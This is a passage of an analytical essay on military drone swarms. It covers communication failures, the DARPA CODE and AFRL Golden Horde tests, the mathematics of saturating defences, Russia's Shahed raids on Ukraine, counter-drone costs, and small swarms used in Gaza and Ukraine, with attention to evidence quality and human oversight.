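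### When messages are late or the group splits

Suppose A's bid in the small auction reaches B three minutes late. By then B has flown most of the way to the north area and has to turn back towards the west. If the bid never arrives, A and B both search the north and neither searches the west. With weapons, the same fault could cause two to strike one target and none to strike another.

Silence is also ambiguous, because if C stops receiving messages from A, A may have crashed or may only be out of range. Reassigning A's area quickly will sometimes send two drones there, waiting will sometimes leave the area unsearched, and no setting avoids both errors.

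When a swarm splits, each part can agree on a plan that conflicts with the other's. *Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Communication Constraints* (2026) simulates drones delivering packages in San Francisco that exchange assignments only within their communication group. If drones from different groups choose the same package, neither can detect the duplication until one of them arrives and claims the package.

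Liu and Zhang measured how much such splits reduce performance. The table gives their averages over thirty random layouts, each with ten aircraft and thirty deliveries with tight deadlines.

| Method | Radio contact | Reachable deliveries completed | Flight distance wasted by reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle algorithm, settled before departure | All aircraft connected | 82% | None |
| Bundle algorithm, settled before departure | 250 metres | 59% | None |
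| Fixed territories, with help for urgent deliveries | 250 metres | 72% | 77 km |
| Bundle algorithm, repeated during flight | 250 metres | 71% | 55 km |
| Liu and Zhang's method | 250 metres | 79% | 45 km |

The auction before departure failed because most aircraft began out of range of one another, so each was in effect the only bidder in its own auction. Another method, designed to assign as many deliveries as possible, did best with full contact, completing 90%, but it also lost the most with short-range radios, falling to 25%.

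Repeating the auction in flight helped, but it caused a new problem when separated groups met again. Each group had its own list of winners, and an aircraft that had almost reached a delivery could lose it to a slightly better bid. In the median run, the thirty deliveries changed owner 660 times in total. This count is somewhat inflated because an aircraft that loses one task also releases the later ones in its list. Liu and Zhang's method had a median of 19 changes. It discourages aircraft from claiming distant tasks and prevents rivals from taking over a delivery in its final stage.

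Fixed territories did about as well as the repeated auction, which suggests that negotiation is not always worth the radio traffic it requires. However, the simulation did not include aircraft failures, which are the main reason to prefer negotiation. Both this study and Lott and Honary's concentrate on limited range and lost messages rather than deliberate enemy interference.

### CODE: one commander, several aircraft

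Through its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to build collaboration that would survive such conditions. Most American military drones each needed a pilot and a sensor operator, supported by many analysts. According to its *CODE* programme summary, DARPA wanted one commander to be able to direct all the aircraft on a mission. The aircraft would assess their own condition and surroundings and recommend joint actions, which the commander would approve or reject. DARPA planned to add the software to existing aircraft instead of building new ones.

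In 2018 DARPA held three weeks of ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, using up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft as stand-ins for strike aircraft. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that a human commander gave the aircraft objectives, and they searched for and engaged both planned and unexpected targets behind simulated air defences. When the testers denied them communications and satellite navigation for extended periods, the aircraft kept to the intent of the mission plan "without live human direction".

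The final demonstration followed at Yuma in February 2019. Six RQ-23 Tigershark drones flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft in four runs, while a team in a small operations centre activated virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. DARPA (2019) reported that the drones achieved their objectives even with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Previously, a drone that lost contact with its operator fell back on its last programmed mission, but with CODE the group could keep sharing information and respond to new threats.

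These trials are better evidence of collaboration than the Perdix announcement, because DARPA describes aircraft allocating objectives among themselves, which local spacing rules cannot do. The evidence that the aircraft would perform well in war is weaker, because DARPA gave no figures for targets missed, tasks duplicated or aircraft lost. The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for, and the opposing defences were simulated. The 2018 account mentions "minimal communication" among the aircraft, so "communications offline" probably means that they lost the link to the commander but kept some links within the group.

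The critical moment for human oversight is when the aircraft lose their link to the commander. While the link works, a person can reject a recommendation. CODE was meant to let the aircraft continue after the link failed, when they could no longer receive approval. DARPA wrote that the aircraft would engage targets "as appropriate under established rules of engagement", but its public accounts do not explain whether an attack would still need approval after contact was lost. A commander could approve a type of target in advance, but would then be judging before the situation was known. If the commander instead forbade attacks without a link, an enemy could prevent them by jamming.

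CODE's manager told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that CODE was not a swarm. They compare it instead to a wolf pack or a basketball team, whose capable members share a plan and coordinate with few messages. This is close to Clough's "team" and is collaboration in the sense used here. DARPA closed its part of the programme in 2019 and handed the software to the Navy's aviation command, which offered it to the other armed services.

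### Golden Horde: bombs that choose among targets

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), where Clough had worked, applied similar ideas to bombs in its Golden Horde programme. Engineers fitted the Small Diameter Bomb, a guided bomb already in service, with a radio, a processor and a seeker that could home in on GPS jammers. The bombs could exchange information after release and divide targets among themselves.

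On 15 December 2020 an F-16 fighter released two of these bombs. They established communication with each other and detected a jammer. Using rules of engagement that a mission planner had loaded beforehand, they determined that the jammer was not a top-priority target and together identified the two that were. They hit neither because, according to AFRL, an "improper weapon software load" prevented the commands for the new targets from being sent to the navigation system. The bombs instead flew to a fail-safe location that the planners had set in advance.

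Air & Space Forces Magazine gave the same cause, but it was quoting AFRL's announcement, so this is not independent confirmation. The next test, on 19 February 2021, supports the explanation. Four bombs identified a target that appeared during the flight, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times. AFRL said the team had corrected the software and checked it in simulations with the real hardware. No published test report gives more detail about the fault.

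The first test is therefore little evidence against the bombs' ability to agree on targets, because the fault came between choosing the targets and steering towards them. Someone monitoring only the bombs' messages would have seen a correct choice of targets while the bombs flew somewhere else. The fail-safe location limited the consequences, but it only protects people if planners choose a place that is still empty when the bombs arrive.

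The third and last flight test took place on 25 May 2021 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Two F-16s released six bombs, which formed a network with one another and a ground station. AFRL (2021) reported three new objectives, all of which the test met:

- The radio network connected six bombs and the ground station, after two and then four bombs in the earlier tests.
- The ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target during the flight.
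- Two bombs struck a single target at the same moment, while two others made a synchronised attack on two targets.

Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* also reports that the weapons worked as designed and guided successfully to their targets. The target update showed that people could still redirect the group after release, but not that they could have understood and corrected a bad choice in the time left.

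Three flights, with two, four and six bombs, are a small sample, and AFRL published no miss distances or radio performance measurements. It had also cancelled planned flights with collaborating decoys and did not intend to field the technology on this bomb. Work moved to the Colosseum, a simulation environment where virtual copies of weapons could fly alongside real ones.

### Whether choosing a play counts as collaboration

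Both programmes, like the Perdix test, used "plays". In Golden Horde, a play is an established group behaviour that the bombs can turn on or off when they meet certain conditions. Janes' *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* explains that planners load the playbook before the mission. According to the article, the weapons select only from its plays and cannot violate the rules of engagement, so AFRL calls them semi-autonomous.

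One could argue that this is only an elaborate reaction, like that of a thermostat with more settings. People wrote both the plays and the conditions that trigger them, so the bombs do not invent tactics.

A play still leaves some decisions to the bombs. In the second test, they had to share information, evaluate several targets and decide which bomb would strike each one. A play that requires four bombs to strike four different targets allows 24 possible assignments, and one with six bombs and six targets allows 720. The bombs can therefore collaborate in dividing up the targets even when the choice of play is a reaction. AFRL has not reported disabling a bomb in flight to see whether another would take over its target, so it is unclear how far the bombs could adapt to losses.

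A fixed set of plays makes a swarm somewhat more predictable, because people can examine the list beforehand, remove behaviours they don't want and rehearse the rest. They still may not know which play a sensor reading will trigger or, as with Perdix, which vehicle will go where. Which weapon takes which target may not matter much if every possible target is lawful and the weapons are identical, but it matters more if one target is beside a hospital and the weapons differ in accuracy or explosive power.

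Even if the bombs cannot violate their rules, as claimed, they could still attack the wrong target. Software can stop a bomb from attacking anything it classifies as forbidden, but it cannot guarantee that the classification is right. A bomb that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher could attack the bus without breaking a rule. The playbook also suits only the kinds of events its designers foresaw. Adding plays would cover more situations, but testers would have more combinations to check.

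Giles (2018), in *Mission-Based Architecture for Swarm Composability*, tried to make such libraries easier to manage. Her dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School divides a mission into phases, then tactics, plays and finally algorithms. Its sixteen tactics include tracking, relaying communications and attacking. Giles found that the scheme made parts easier to reuse across missions and swarm design more accessible to users. The layers also make it clearer where commanders can intervene, since they can select a tactic without understanding the algorithm that calculates each path. The modules still need testing together, because two plays that work separately may interfere when one follows the other.

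*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes newer software from the American company MSBAI, in which machine-learning models propose actions and a separate rules engine checks every consequential one against hard limits. A person can override it. The company says that in simulation the software coordinates teams of 200 aircraft, far more than flew in CODE or Golden Horde. By the paper's own account, however, its strongest evidence is in fluid dynamics and space operations. Such a checker is more flexible than a playbook, which restricts what a swarm can attempt, because it lets the swarm propose new plans and blocks only those that break a limit. But a harmful plan could still pass if nobody had written a limit that excluded it.

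## Overwhelming a defence by numbers: the attacked warship and the Shahed raids

The simplest argument for swarms is that they can outnumber a defence. If a defence can stop only twenty attackers, the twenty-first gets through, even if its software can only fly it to a point on a map. Scharre (2014) argued in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* that swarms could bring greater mass, coordination, intelligence and speed to the battlefield. Of these, mass, or sheer numbers, has the most evidence from war, because Russia has sent tens of thousands of long-range drones against Ukraine.

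### What numbers provide without collaboration

In *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity*, Scharre (2015) worries that the US was buying fewer ships and aircraft because each cost more, which let an enemy concentrate its missiles on fewer targets. From 2001 to 2008, the base budgets of the US Navy and Air Force grew by 22% and 27% after inflation, yet the number of ships fell by 10% and the number of aircraft by 20%. Scharre contrasts this with 1944, when the Allies were building over 51,000 tanks a year to Germany's 17,800 and wore down an opponent whose tanks were often better.

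Uncrewed vehicles might bring such numbers back. They have no crew to protect, so builders can leave out armour and commanders can accept losses. The table divides the main advantages Scharre claims into what numbers provide and what collaboration adds.

| Advantage | From numbers alone | Added by collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | The enemy has to find and hit many targets instead of a few | Vehicles that are far apart can still work on one task |
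| Expendability | The force can lose vehicles and keep going | Survivors take over the lost vehicles' tasks |
| Gradual loss of capability | Losing one vehicle in ten removes about a tenth of the force | Survivors rearrange themselves to cover the gap |
| Saturation | More attackers arrive than the defence can engage | The group can adjust to losses and delays |
| Lower cost per vehicle | Simple vehicles are cheap to build in bulk | None; sensors and radios usually raise the price |
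| Shared sensing and deception | Little, beyond giving the enemy more to look at | Vehicles combine measurements, vote on what a target is, or imitate a larger formation |

The third advantage holds only if the vehicles are interchangeable. If only one drone in a group of ten carries a radar, losing it reduces the group's capability by far more than a tenth. Scharre recommended a mix of cheap and expensive vehicles, and did not expect the cheap ones to replace the expensive ones everywhere.

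Scharre's economic argument is that large numbers of drones force the defender to spend money. *The Coming Swarm* (Scharre, 2014), a preview of the longer study, describes two adversaries who keep answering each other's innovations, while one uses many cheap systems to impose costs on the other. Scharre hoped that the United States would be the side with the numbers. However, according to *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), cheap drones have spread massed precision attacks to many other forces, and American troops will probably face them in any future conflict.

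### Lanchester's square law

The usual mathematical support for mass comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who modelled combat at the time of the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers of machines on two sides. Each machine on side A destroys a enemies per minute, and each on side B destroys b. The losses are then:

- dA/dt = −bB
- dB/dt = −aA

The quantity aA² − bB² therefore stays constant throughout the fight, so a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. This is why *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, from the US Army War College, describes a force of twice the size as four times as deadly.

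If 100 drones fight 50 of equal quality until the smaller side has none left, the larger side keeps √(100² − 50²), or about 87, and loses only about 13. To fight to a draw, each of the 50 would have to be four times as effective as each of the 100. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* cites a historical comparison from the research organisation RAND, in which Germany's Me 262 jet fighter was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, three Mustangs for every jet would have cancelled that advantage.

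The square law assumes that every machine can see and shoot at every enemy, that each moves to a new target as soon as it destroys one, that neither side receives reinforcements, and that effectiveness stays constant. If the machines meet in separate duels, the larger side loses 50 drones in destroying 50, and the benefit of numbers is only proportional. The assumption about moving to new targets also implies some coordination. Drones waste shots if they keep firing at a target that another has already destroyed, so a large group that allocates targets badly will do worse than the square law predicts.

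Another reason it fits a raid on a city or a ship poorly is that an exploding drone is used up whether or not it succeeds, and it usually doesn't shoot at the weapons trying to stop it. The salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval analyst, fit this case better. In their basic form, they subtract the missiles a defence can stop from those that arrive, then divide the remainder by the number of hits needed to disable a ship.

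### When a defence runs out of shots

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the subtraction. A defence has 20 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of destroying the drone it is fired at. The defenders share their shots out evenly and cannot reload during the raid.

| Attacking drones | Interceptors available for each | Expected number getting through | Share getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
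| 10 | Two | 0.4 | 4% |
| 20 | One | 4 | 20% |
| 40 | One for every second drone | 24 | 60% |
| 80 | One for every fourth drone | 64 | 80% |

With 10 attackers, a drone survives only if both interceptors fired at it miss, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With 20 or more attackers, the expected number getting through is the number of attackers minus 16, because the 20 interceptors destroy 16 drones on average. Going from 10 attackers to 40 therefore raises the expected number getting through from 0.4 to 24, a sixtyfold increase, even if the drones do not communicate.

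The defenders' coordination matters too. If each of the 20 interceptors targeted one of 20 drones at random, about 8.8 drones would get through instead of 4. The model also assumes the two misses are independent, which would be wrong if, say, fog caused both.

### A destroyer against eight drones

*UAV Swarm Attack* (Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues, 2012), by eight master's students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, studied a similar problem for a specific ship. In its scenario, a non-state group launches five to ten explosive drones at an American destroyer on its way to a port visit. The main version has eight drones. People steer four of them by remote control, and the other four home in on the ship's radar.

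The students built the model in Microsoft Excel. In each run, the drones pass through three layers of defence, and random draws determine which drones the ship detects and which its guns destroy. Over 500 runs with eight drones, an average of 3.82 hit the ship, and the most common result was four. With ten drones, the average rose to 5.4. The average number that failed to hit rose only from about 4.2 to 4.6, so the defence was already close to its limit with eight drones, and most of the extra drones got through.

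They then tested improvements and found that better guns helped more than better sensors. The three most cost-effective upgrades were additional automatic close-in guns, jamming equipment and decoys to lure the radar-seeking drones. The costs below are in 2013 dollars and cover twelve years of service. The last column shows each step's added cost per hit avoided.

| Defences | Average hits from eight drones | Total cost per ship | Added cost for each hit avoided |
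|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ship | 3.82 | None | None |
| Two more close-in guns | 2.50 | $13.2 million | $10 million |
| Guns and jamming | 1.56 | $29.7 million | $18 million |
| Guns, jamming and radar decoys | 1.12 | $46.2 million | $37 million |

Each additional hit avoided costs the defender more, which supports Scharre's point about imposing costs. However, a ship keeps its guns after one attack, while the attacker has to buy new drones.

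The figures are a poor guide to how a real destroyer would fare. To keep the work unclassified, the students used public data and filled the gaps with assumptions, which they called placeholder values. They also gave two different values for the close-in guns' firing cycle. The model leaves out the ship's missiles and counts hits, not damage. Warrior Maven's *How Did a US Navy Warship Destroy a Houthi-Fired 14-Drone Attack Swarm* describes an American warship defeating more drones than the simulated ship could handle. This suggests that leaving out most of a ship's defences matters, although one success doesn't refute an average. The simulated drones also exchange no information, so the study covers the effect of numbers but not of collaboration.

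### The Shahed raids

Russia's campaign against Ukraine tests the argument on a much larger scale. Its main weapon is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies to its target and explodes. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, counted about 56,700 Russian air attacks in 2025, more than four times as many as in 2024, and drones made up 96% of them. Russia launched more than 500 drones on each of fifteen nights. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X* reports 810 drones and 13 missiles on the night of 7 September 2025, a record at the time. The foundation reports larger waves in 2026, including 948 drones within 24 hours on 24 April and 892 on 13 May.

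The daily average has also grown. Re: Russia, an analysis website, puts it at about 115 drones in the first half of 2025, 180 in the following months and 240 in March and April 2026. The average was about 273 in the week of 22 to 28 November 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

The share of drones that Ukraine stops fell from 98% in February 2025 to 80% in October, but then recovered. Kyiv Dialogue gives 91.5% for May 2026 and 90.1% for June. If numbers alone decided the outcome, the share should have fallen steadily. Interfax-Ukraine's *Air defense downs 126 of 141 Russian drones* covers a single night in November 2026. The last column of the table is drones launched minus drones stopped, rounded for the longer periods.

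| Period | Drones launched | Share stopped | Drones not stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 5,300 | 80% | 1,060 | Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Kyiv Dialogue |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90% | 570 | Kyiv Dialogue |
| 22–28 November 2026 | Over 1,900 | 83% | 325 | UA.News |
| Night of 17 November 2026 | 141 | 89% | 15 | Interfax-Ukraine |
| Night of 28 November 2026 | 140 | 72% | 39 | UA.News |

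Russia launched more drones in June 2026 than in October 2025, but only about half as many got past the defences. Saturation depends on the size of the defence as well as the size of the raid, and Ukraine had strengthened its defence in between. The two November nights had almost the same number of drones but quite different results, so something other than the number of drones must have affected the outcome.

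Speed explains part of it. Russia has added jet-powered Shaheds, which are harder to catch, and in the week of 22 to 28 November they made up nearly 60% of the drones launched. Ukraine stopped 77.4% of the jets and 91% of the other drones, so about 255 of the roughly 325 drones that got past were jets. In the attack on the night of 17 November, which was still going on when the Air Force reported, 14 of the 15 drones not yet stopped were jets. Improving the individual drone helped Russia get past the defence in a way that launching more drones had not.

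All these rates come from Ukrainian military reports and need careful interpretation. They count drones diverted by jamming as well as those shot down, and they include decoys. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 5,131 launches in October 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones and about 40% were decoys. A decoy that draws a missile has served its purpose, yet the statistics count it as a Ukrainian success. Conversely, a drone that gets past the defences may still miss its target or crash.

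High interception rates have not prevented serious damage. *The Geography of Coercion*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, analysed regional damage reports from 2023 to early 2026. It found that reported damage increased sharply, and it lists the rapid growth in Shahed launches among the influences on the campaign. The drones' share of the damage is hard to isolate because missiles also contribute. In June 2026 Russia was still mounting two to four major attacks a month, each with more than 600 drones and more than 50 missiles in a night, and Ukraine stopped only 41% of the ballistic missiles that month.

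Attackers also face practical limits on how many drones they can launch. Russia missed its production targets in 2025, when Ukraine was striking the factories and their suppliers. Re: Russia points out that launch sites are another constraint, and in early 2025 Russia was using only seven. It was unclear whether the drones in the record raids of spring 2026 came from higher production or from months of stockpiling.

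### Whether the Shaheds form a swarm

The Shahed raids are mostly a test of large numbers of drones that do not collaborate. A Shahed that follows its own route to preset coordinates is a pre-programmed drone, like those that attacked the Russian airbase in Syria in 2018. People planned the combination of drones, decoys and missiles beforehand. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) found that most drones on both sides still had human pilots and that few belonged to wider networks.

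That may be changing. In its outlook for 2026, the Konrad Adenauer Foundation expressed concern about modified weapons and control systems on the Russian drones. But a radio aboard a Shahed would not by itself make a group of them collaborate. It might only carry video to an operator, or relay the operator's commands to a drone further away. Launch totals and interception rates don't show whether the drones use such a link to divide targets among themselves.

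The 948 drones in 24 hours averaged one every 91 seconds, and they would have arrived in clusters. No single person could have judged them all. Ukraine spread the work among aircraft, missile units, jamming units, mobile gun teams and crews flying interceptor drones. The raids therefore suggest that humans can still supervise the defence against a very large attack, provided that the defender has enough people and the drones arrive over a wide area and a long night. One ship facing eight drones at once has too few people, and the drones all arrive at the same place and time.

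### Cheaper ways to stop a drone

*What Exactly Did Russia Achieve by Striking Ukraine's Infrastructure*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, cites an estimate of around $35,000 per drone from CSIS, an American think tank. At that price, Russia spent about $175,000 on launches for each drone that got past the defences in October 2025 and about $350,000 in June 2026. These figures are rough because decoys cost less than strike drones and jet-powered drones presumably cost more.

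If an interceptor succeeds 80% of the time, the defence uses an average of 1.25 interceptors for each drone it destroys. It then spends less than the attacker only if each interceptor costs under $28,000. Many air defence missiles cost far more than that, which is why Scharre wrote that the cost exchange favours the attacker. This comparison leaves out the value of whatever the drone would have hit, and an expensive missile may be worth buying if it saves a power station. Supply can also limit the defence more than price does. In late November 2026 President Zelensky told officials to find out when partners would deliver the interceptor missiles they had promised.

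Interceptor drones are the most direct reply, because they let the defender also field large numbers of cheap drones. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation reported in late 2025 that Ukraine had successfully used one model, the Sting, against the jet-powered Geran-3. The advantage may be temporary. Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year* reports that Russia introduced jet-powered drones when gun teams became effective against propeller-driven Shaheds, and then faster models when interceptors began to catch the jet-powered ones. Interceptors that coordinate with each other raise further problems, which belong in the discussion of swarms fighting swarms.

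Jamming can counter drones without using up a missile for each one. In the destroyer study, jamming alone reduced the average number of hits from 3.82 to 2.57, almost as much as the extra guns did, although it worked only on the four remote-controlled drones. When drones collaborate, a jammer can also disrupt the group's task allocation without bringing any drone down.

Microwave weapons come closest to countering saturation itself. Scharre's argument relied on most defences engaging one target at a time. Even lasers do this, because they need several seconds on each drone. A microwave beam can damage the electronics of every drone within it. In the invented example, 24 of 40 drones got past 20 interceptors. If a beam covered all 40 and disabled 80% of them, only 8 would get through, and doubling the raid would only double that number to 16.

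Britain announced a trial of a radio-frequency directed energy weapon in April 2025. Rozouvan's *UK radio frequency directed energy weapon downs first UAV swarm in test* reports that soldiers in Wales brought down two swarms in a single engagement and defeated more than 100 drones across all the trials. Army Technology's *UK develop RF directed energy weapon* reported this total as a swarm of up to 100, but the Czech site Centrum.cz points out that the total does not mean one shot brought down a hundred drones. Rozouvan does not give the size of the two swarms or any sign that the drones in them adjusted to one another.

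The weapon works against drones that resist jamming, because it attacks their circuits and not only their radio links. The Ministry of Defence estimated that each shot would cost 10p if the weapon were developed into operational service, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. That estimate excludes the cost of the weapon and its crew.

Its range is the more serious limitation. Army Technology gives the range as one kilometre, which a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers in 20 seconds. It could protect a ship or a command post, but not most of a city. Zona Militar quotes the first British soldier to bring down drones with it, who hoped its range and power would improve. A wide beam can also harm the defender's own electronics.

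Thales, which leads the weapon's development, later tested an upgraded version on 80 one-kilogram quadcopters. The company told Janes that the weapon downed them one at a time and that the test did not involve a swarm. The British ministry had not bought that version. The evidence that microwaves can defeat several small drones together is therefore encouraging but limited, and neither test used anything like a jet-powered Shahed.

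### What a more capable drone costs

Money spent on making drones collaborate can't be spent on buying more of them. The software costs little to copy once it is written, but every collaborating drone needs its own sensors, radio and processor.

Suppose these additions double the price, so that 20 collaborating drones cost as much as 40 simple ones. Against the 20 interceptors in the earlier example, 24 of the simple drones would get through but only 4 of the collaborating ones. To justify its price, each collaborating drone would have to be six times as useful as a simple one, or much harder to stop. Against only 5 interceptors, 36 simple drones or 16 collaborating ones would get through, and a collaborating drone would need to be worth only a little more than two simple ones.

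This calculation favours simple drones when the defence is strong and the targets are fixed, as in much of Russia's campaign. A power station does not move, so the attacker can decide before launch where each drone goes. Collaboration is easier to justify when targets move, when nobody knows their position at launch, or when a force is short of pilots. Ukraine's small networked strike groups are an attempt to meet such needs.

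## Drone swarms in combat in Gaza and Ukraine

Most of the drone groups used in combat and called swarms have been small. Ukraine's best-known group usually has three drones, and a Russian group that drew wide attention in 2025 had seven. At that size, what a group can do depends less on the number of drones than on what information the drones share and which decisions a person still makes.

### Israel's quadcopters over Gaza

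In May 2021, during eleven days of fighting with Hamas, the Israeli army flew small groups of quadcopters over southern Gaza to find rocket and mortar launchers. UAS Vision, a news site on uncrewed aircraft, repeats a Times of Israel account that each drone watched its own patch of land. When a drone detected a launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the source of the fire. The drones belonged to a previously classified company of paratroopers. According to Defense Update, the company had been a mortar support unit, and the Israeli manufacturer Elbit Systems supplied its first swarms.

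Eshel (2021), in *IDF Debuts Drone Swarms to Seek and Attack Hidden Targets*, reports over 30 missions and dozens of targets, with the drones assessing the damage after each strike. Defense One's *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021) gives the size of a group only as "a small number of drones". It calls them a true swarm but reports no sign of a particularly sophisticated capability.

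Accounts differ most on communication between the drones. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, says the drones communicated and made collective decisions, but acknowledges that little is known about the event. ForkLog's *Israel deploys the world’s first AI-guided drone swarm in real combat*, which summarises a New Scientist report, describes a single network controlled by artificial intelligence, with a human issuing commands. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 reprint from The Economist, says it is unclear how the drones communicated.

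Drones that each watch one patch don't need to send each other messages. A planner could assign the patches before take-off, and each drone would need only a link to the people who order the strikes. As with the Australian Army's surveillance swarm, other drones covering a lost drone's patch would be a sign of collaboration, but the accounts of Gaza don't describe that. The accounts establish that Israel used the drones in combat, but they are weak evidence that the drones collaborated.

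*AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report in To Vima, found that the Israeli military did not appear to have discussed swarming after 2021. The military declined to comment. Some experts suspect technical problems, but secrecy would explain the silence equally well.

### The V2U: coordination by sight

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that dives onto its target with a 2.9-kilogram warhead. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known use in combat to February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, which examined captured drones, reported that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself. It probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored ones. Russia has reportedly used it in groups of two to about six.

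The drones' wings have different colours. According to The Straits Times, a red drone might attack the highest-priority target and an orange one the second-highest. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red drone's target. If it loses sight of the red drone, it risks attacking out of turn, and the drones behind it follow.

Suppose red, orange and yellow drones attack three trucks, which their software ranks in the same order. The published description doesn't cover every case, so the table uses the simplest rule for the rest, which is that a drone moves up one place when the drone ahead of it has missed, disappeared or moved up. Orange and yellow are also assumed to hit whatever they attack.

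| What happens to red | What orange's camera shows | What orange and yellow attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hits truck 1 | A hit | Trucks 2 and 3 | All three trucks hit |
| It misses truck 1 | A miss | Trucks 1 and 2 | The two most important trucks hit |
| Smoke hides it, but it flies on and attacks truck 1 | No red drone | Trucks 1 and 2 | Two drones spent on truck 1, and truck 3 escapes |

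The orange and yellow drones make the same moves in the last two rows. Those moves are right after a miss, because only two drones remain and they should attack the two most important trucks. But the moves waste a drone when smoke is only hiding the red one.

To follow the rule, each V2U needs its place in the order, the colour of the drone ahead, a way to rank targets, and image recognition good enough to tell a hit from a miss. The drones don't need a radio link, which an enemy could jam, but smoke, cloud or darkness can block their view of each other, and losing sight of a drone is as ambiguous as losing radio contact with it.

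Mistakes can also spread down the line. If the second drone in a group of seven loses sight of the first, the five behind it can move up wrongly too. Suppose, for illustration, that each drone has a 5% chance of losing the one ahead and that these failures are independent. At least one link would then break about 10% of the time in a group of three and 26% of the time in a group of seven.

This is cooperation in the sense used here, because each drone only follows a fixed rule. It resembles collaboration because an important target gets a second attacker if the first fails. But if the reports are right, people set the order of attack when they assigned the colours, and the drones do not negotiate over it. Unlike one of Reynolds's boids, which follows whichever neighbours are close, a V2U has to follow a particular neighbour.

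### How good the evidence on the V2U is

Most public information about V2U groups comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, who has inspected recovered drones. On 24 May 2025 he reported that seven V2Us had formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at parked vehicles and people in a market. He believed the drones' colours helped them recognise each other and stay in formation. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* relays the same report but mentions colourful markings on only one of the drones.

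The painted wings are physical evidence, but the rule behind them is an interpretation. The Straits Times gives no source for its account of the takeovers and queue-jumping, and Ukrainian military intelligence did not address swarming. The pattern in Vega and Nowzari's example is also a circle, and drones on a preset path would look much the same from the ground.

The drone's radio equipment has changed at least twice, so the claim that the V2U works without messages is true only of some versions. In mid-2025 it carried a modem for the mobile phone network, which let an operator fly it by camera, and Long War Journal presumed that the drones could also use their radios to communicate with each other. Later that year, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, Beskrestnov had found at least three with no modem. He said such a drone could,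 for example, fly alone along a road or railway looking for targets. His example shows that a single V2U needs no link, but it doesn't show how a group would work.

In early 2026, Beskrestnov reported a Chinese mesh modem on a Russian V2U drone. In a mesh network, each radio relays the others' signals, so a group can extend a connection over a long distance. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* describes the network as a means of controlling drones in real time. V2Us could also use the modem to exchange target data, but its presence does not prove that they do.

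The modem also affects what people can decide. An operator can take over the drone and choose the target while the link works. If there is no link, nobody can call the drone off after launch, so people have to make all their choices beforehand, including the area and the categories of object it should look for. Those categories may not reliably separate civilian from military targets. Long War Journal suggests that, if the drones did select the targets in the market attack themselves, the software may have confused civilian with military vehicles, or someone may have programmed it to attack both.

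By late 2026, the greater change was in the autonomy of individual Russian drones. In *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling*, Beskrestnov says that the V2U and new versions of the cheaper Molniya drone are both in serial use with onboard image recognition. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* quotes the American analyst Rob Lee as saying in December 2026 that this recognition still makes a significant number of errors. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) describes an attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July in which a drone with no connection to its operator selected its own targets and killed three civilians. A drone can therefore operate outside human control without being part of a swarm.

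### Pasika: many drones under one operator

Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, makes a system called Pasika (Ukrainian for "apiary"). It mainly controls first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot normally flies using live video from an onboard camera. Hambling (2025), in *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders*, describes how an operator picks zones on a map and launches several drones together or in sequence. The drones fly to their zones, avoiding each other, and circle there. The operator switches between their video feeds, identifies the targets and tells the drones to strike.

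The drones find their position from the signals of nearby Sine radio units, which replace satellite navigation when the enemy jams it. They also communicate with one another, but the published descriptions do not include bidding for targets or taking over one another's tasks. The operator divides up the work. The software is more like a traffic controller than a team planning an attack, and the drones at most cooperate with one another.

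Sine's founders agree, telling Hambling that Pasika is "not an autonomous swarm". They claim that it makes operators three to five times as efficient, but don't explain how they measured this. They also say that over 100 Ukrainian manufacturers have integrated Sine modules or Pasika features, though that figure doesn't measure how many units fly drones in groups. In late 2025, users were still running small numbers of drones. A single user, an operator in Ukraine's National Guard, told The Economist that Pasika was highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have moved too fast for drones sent one at a time.

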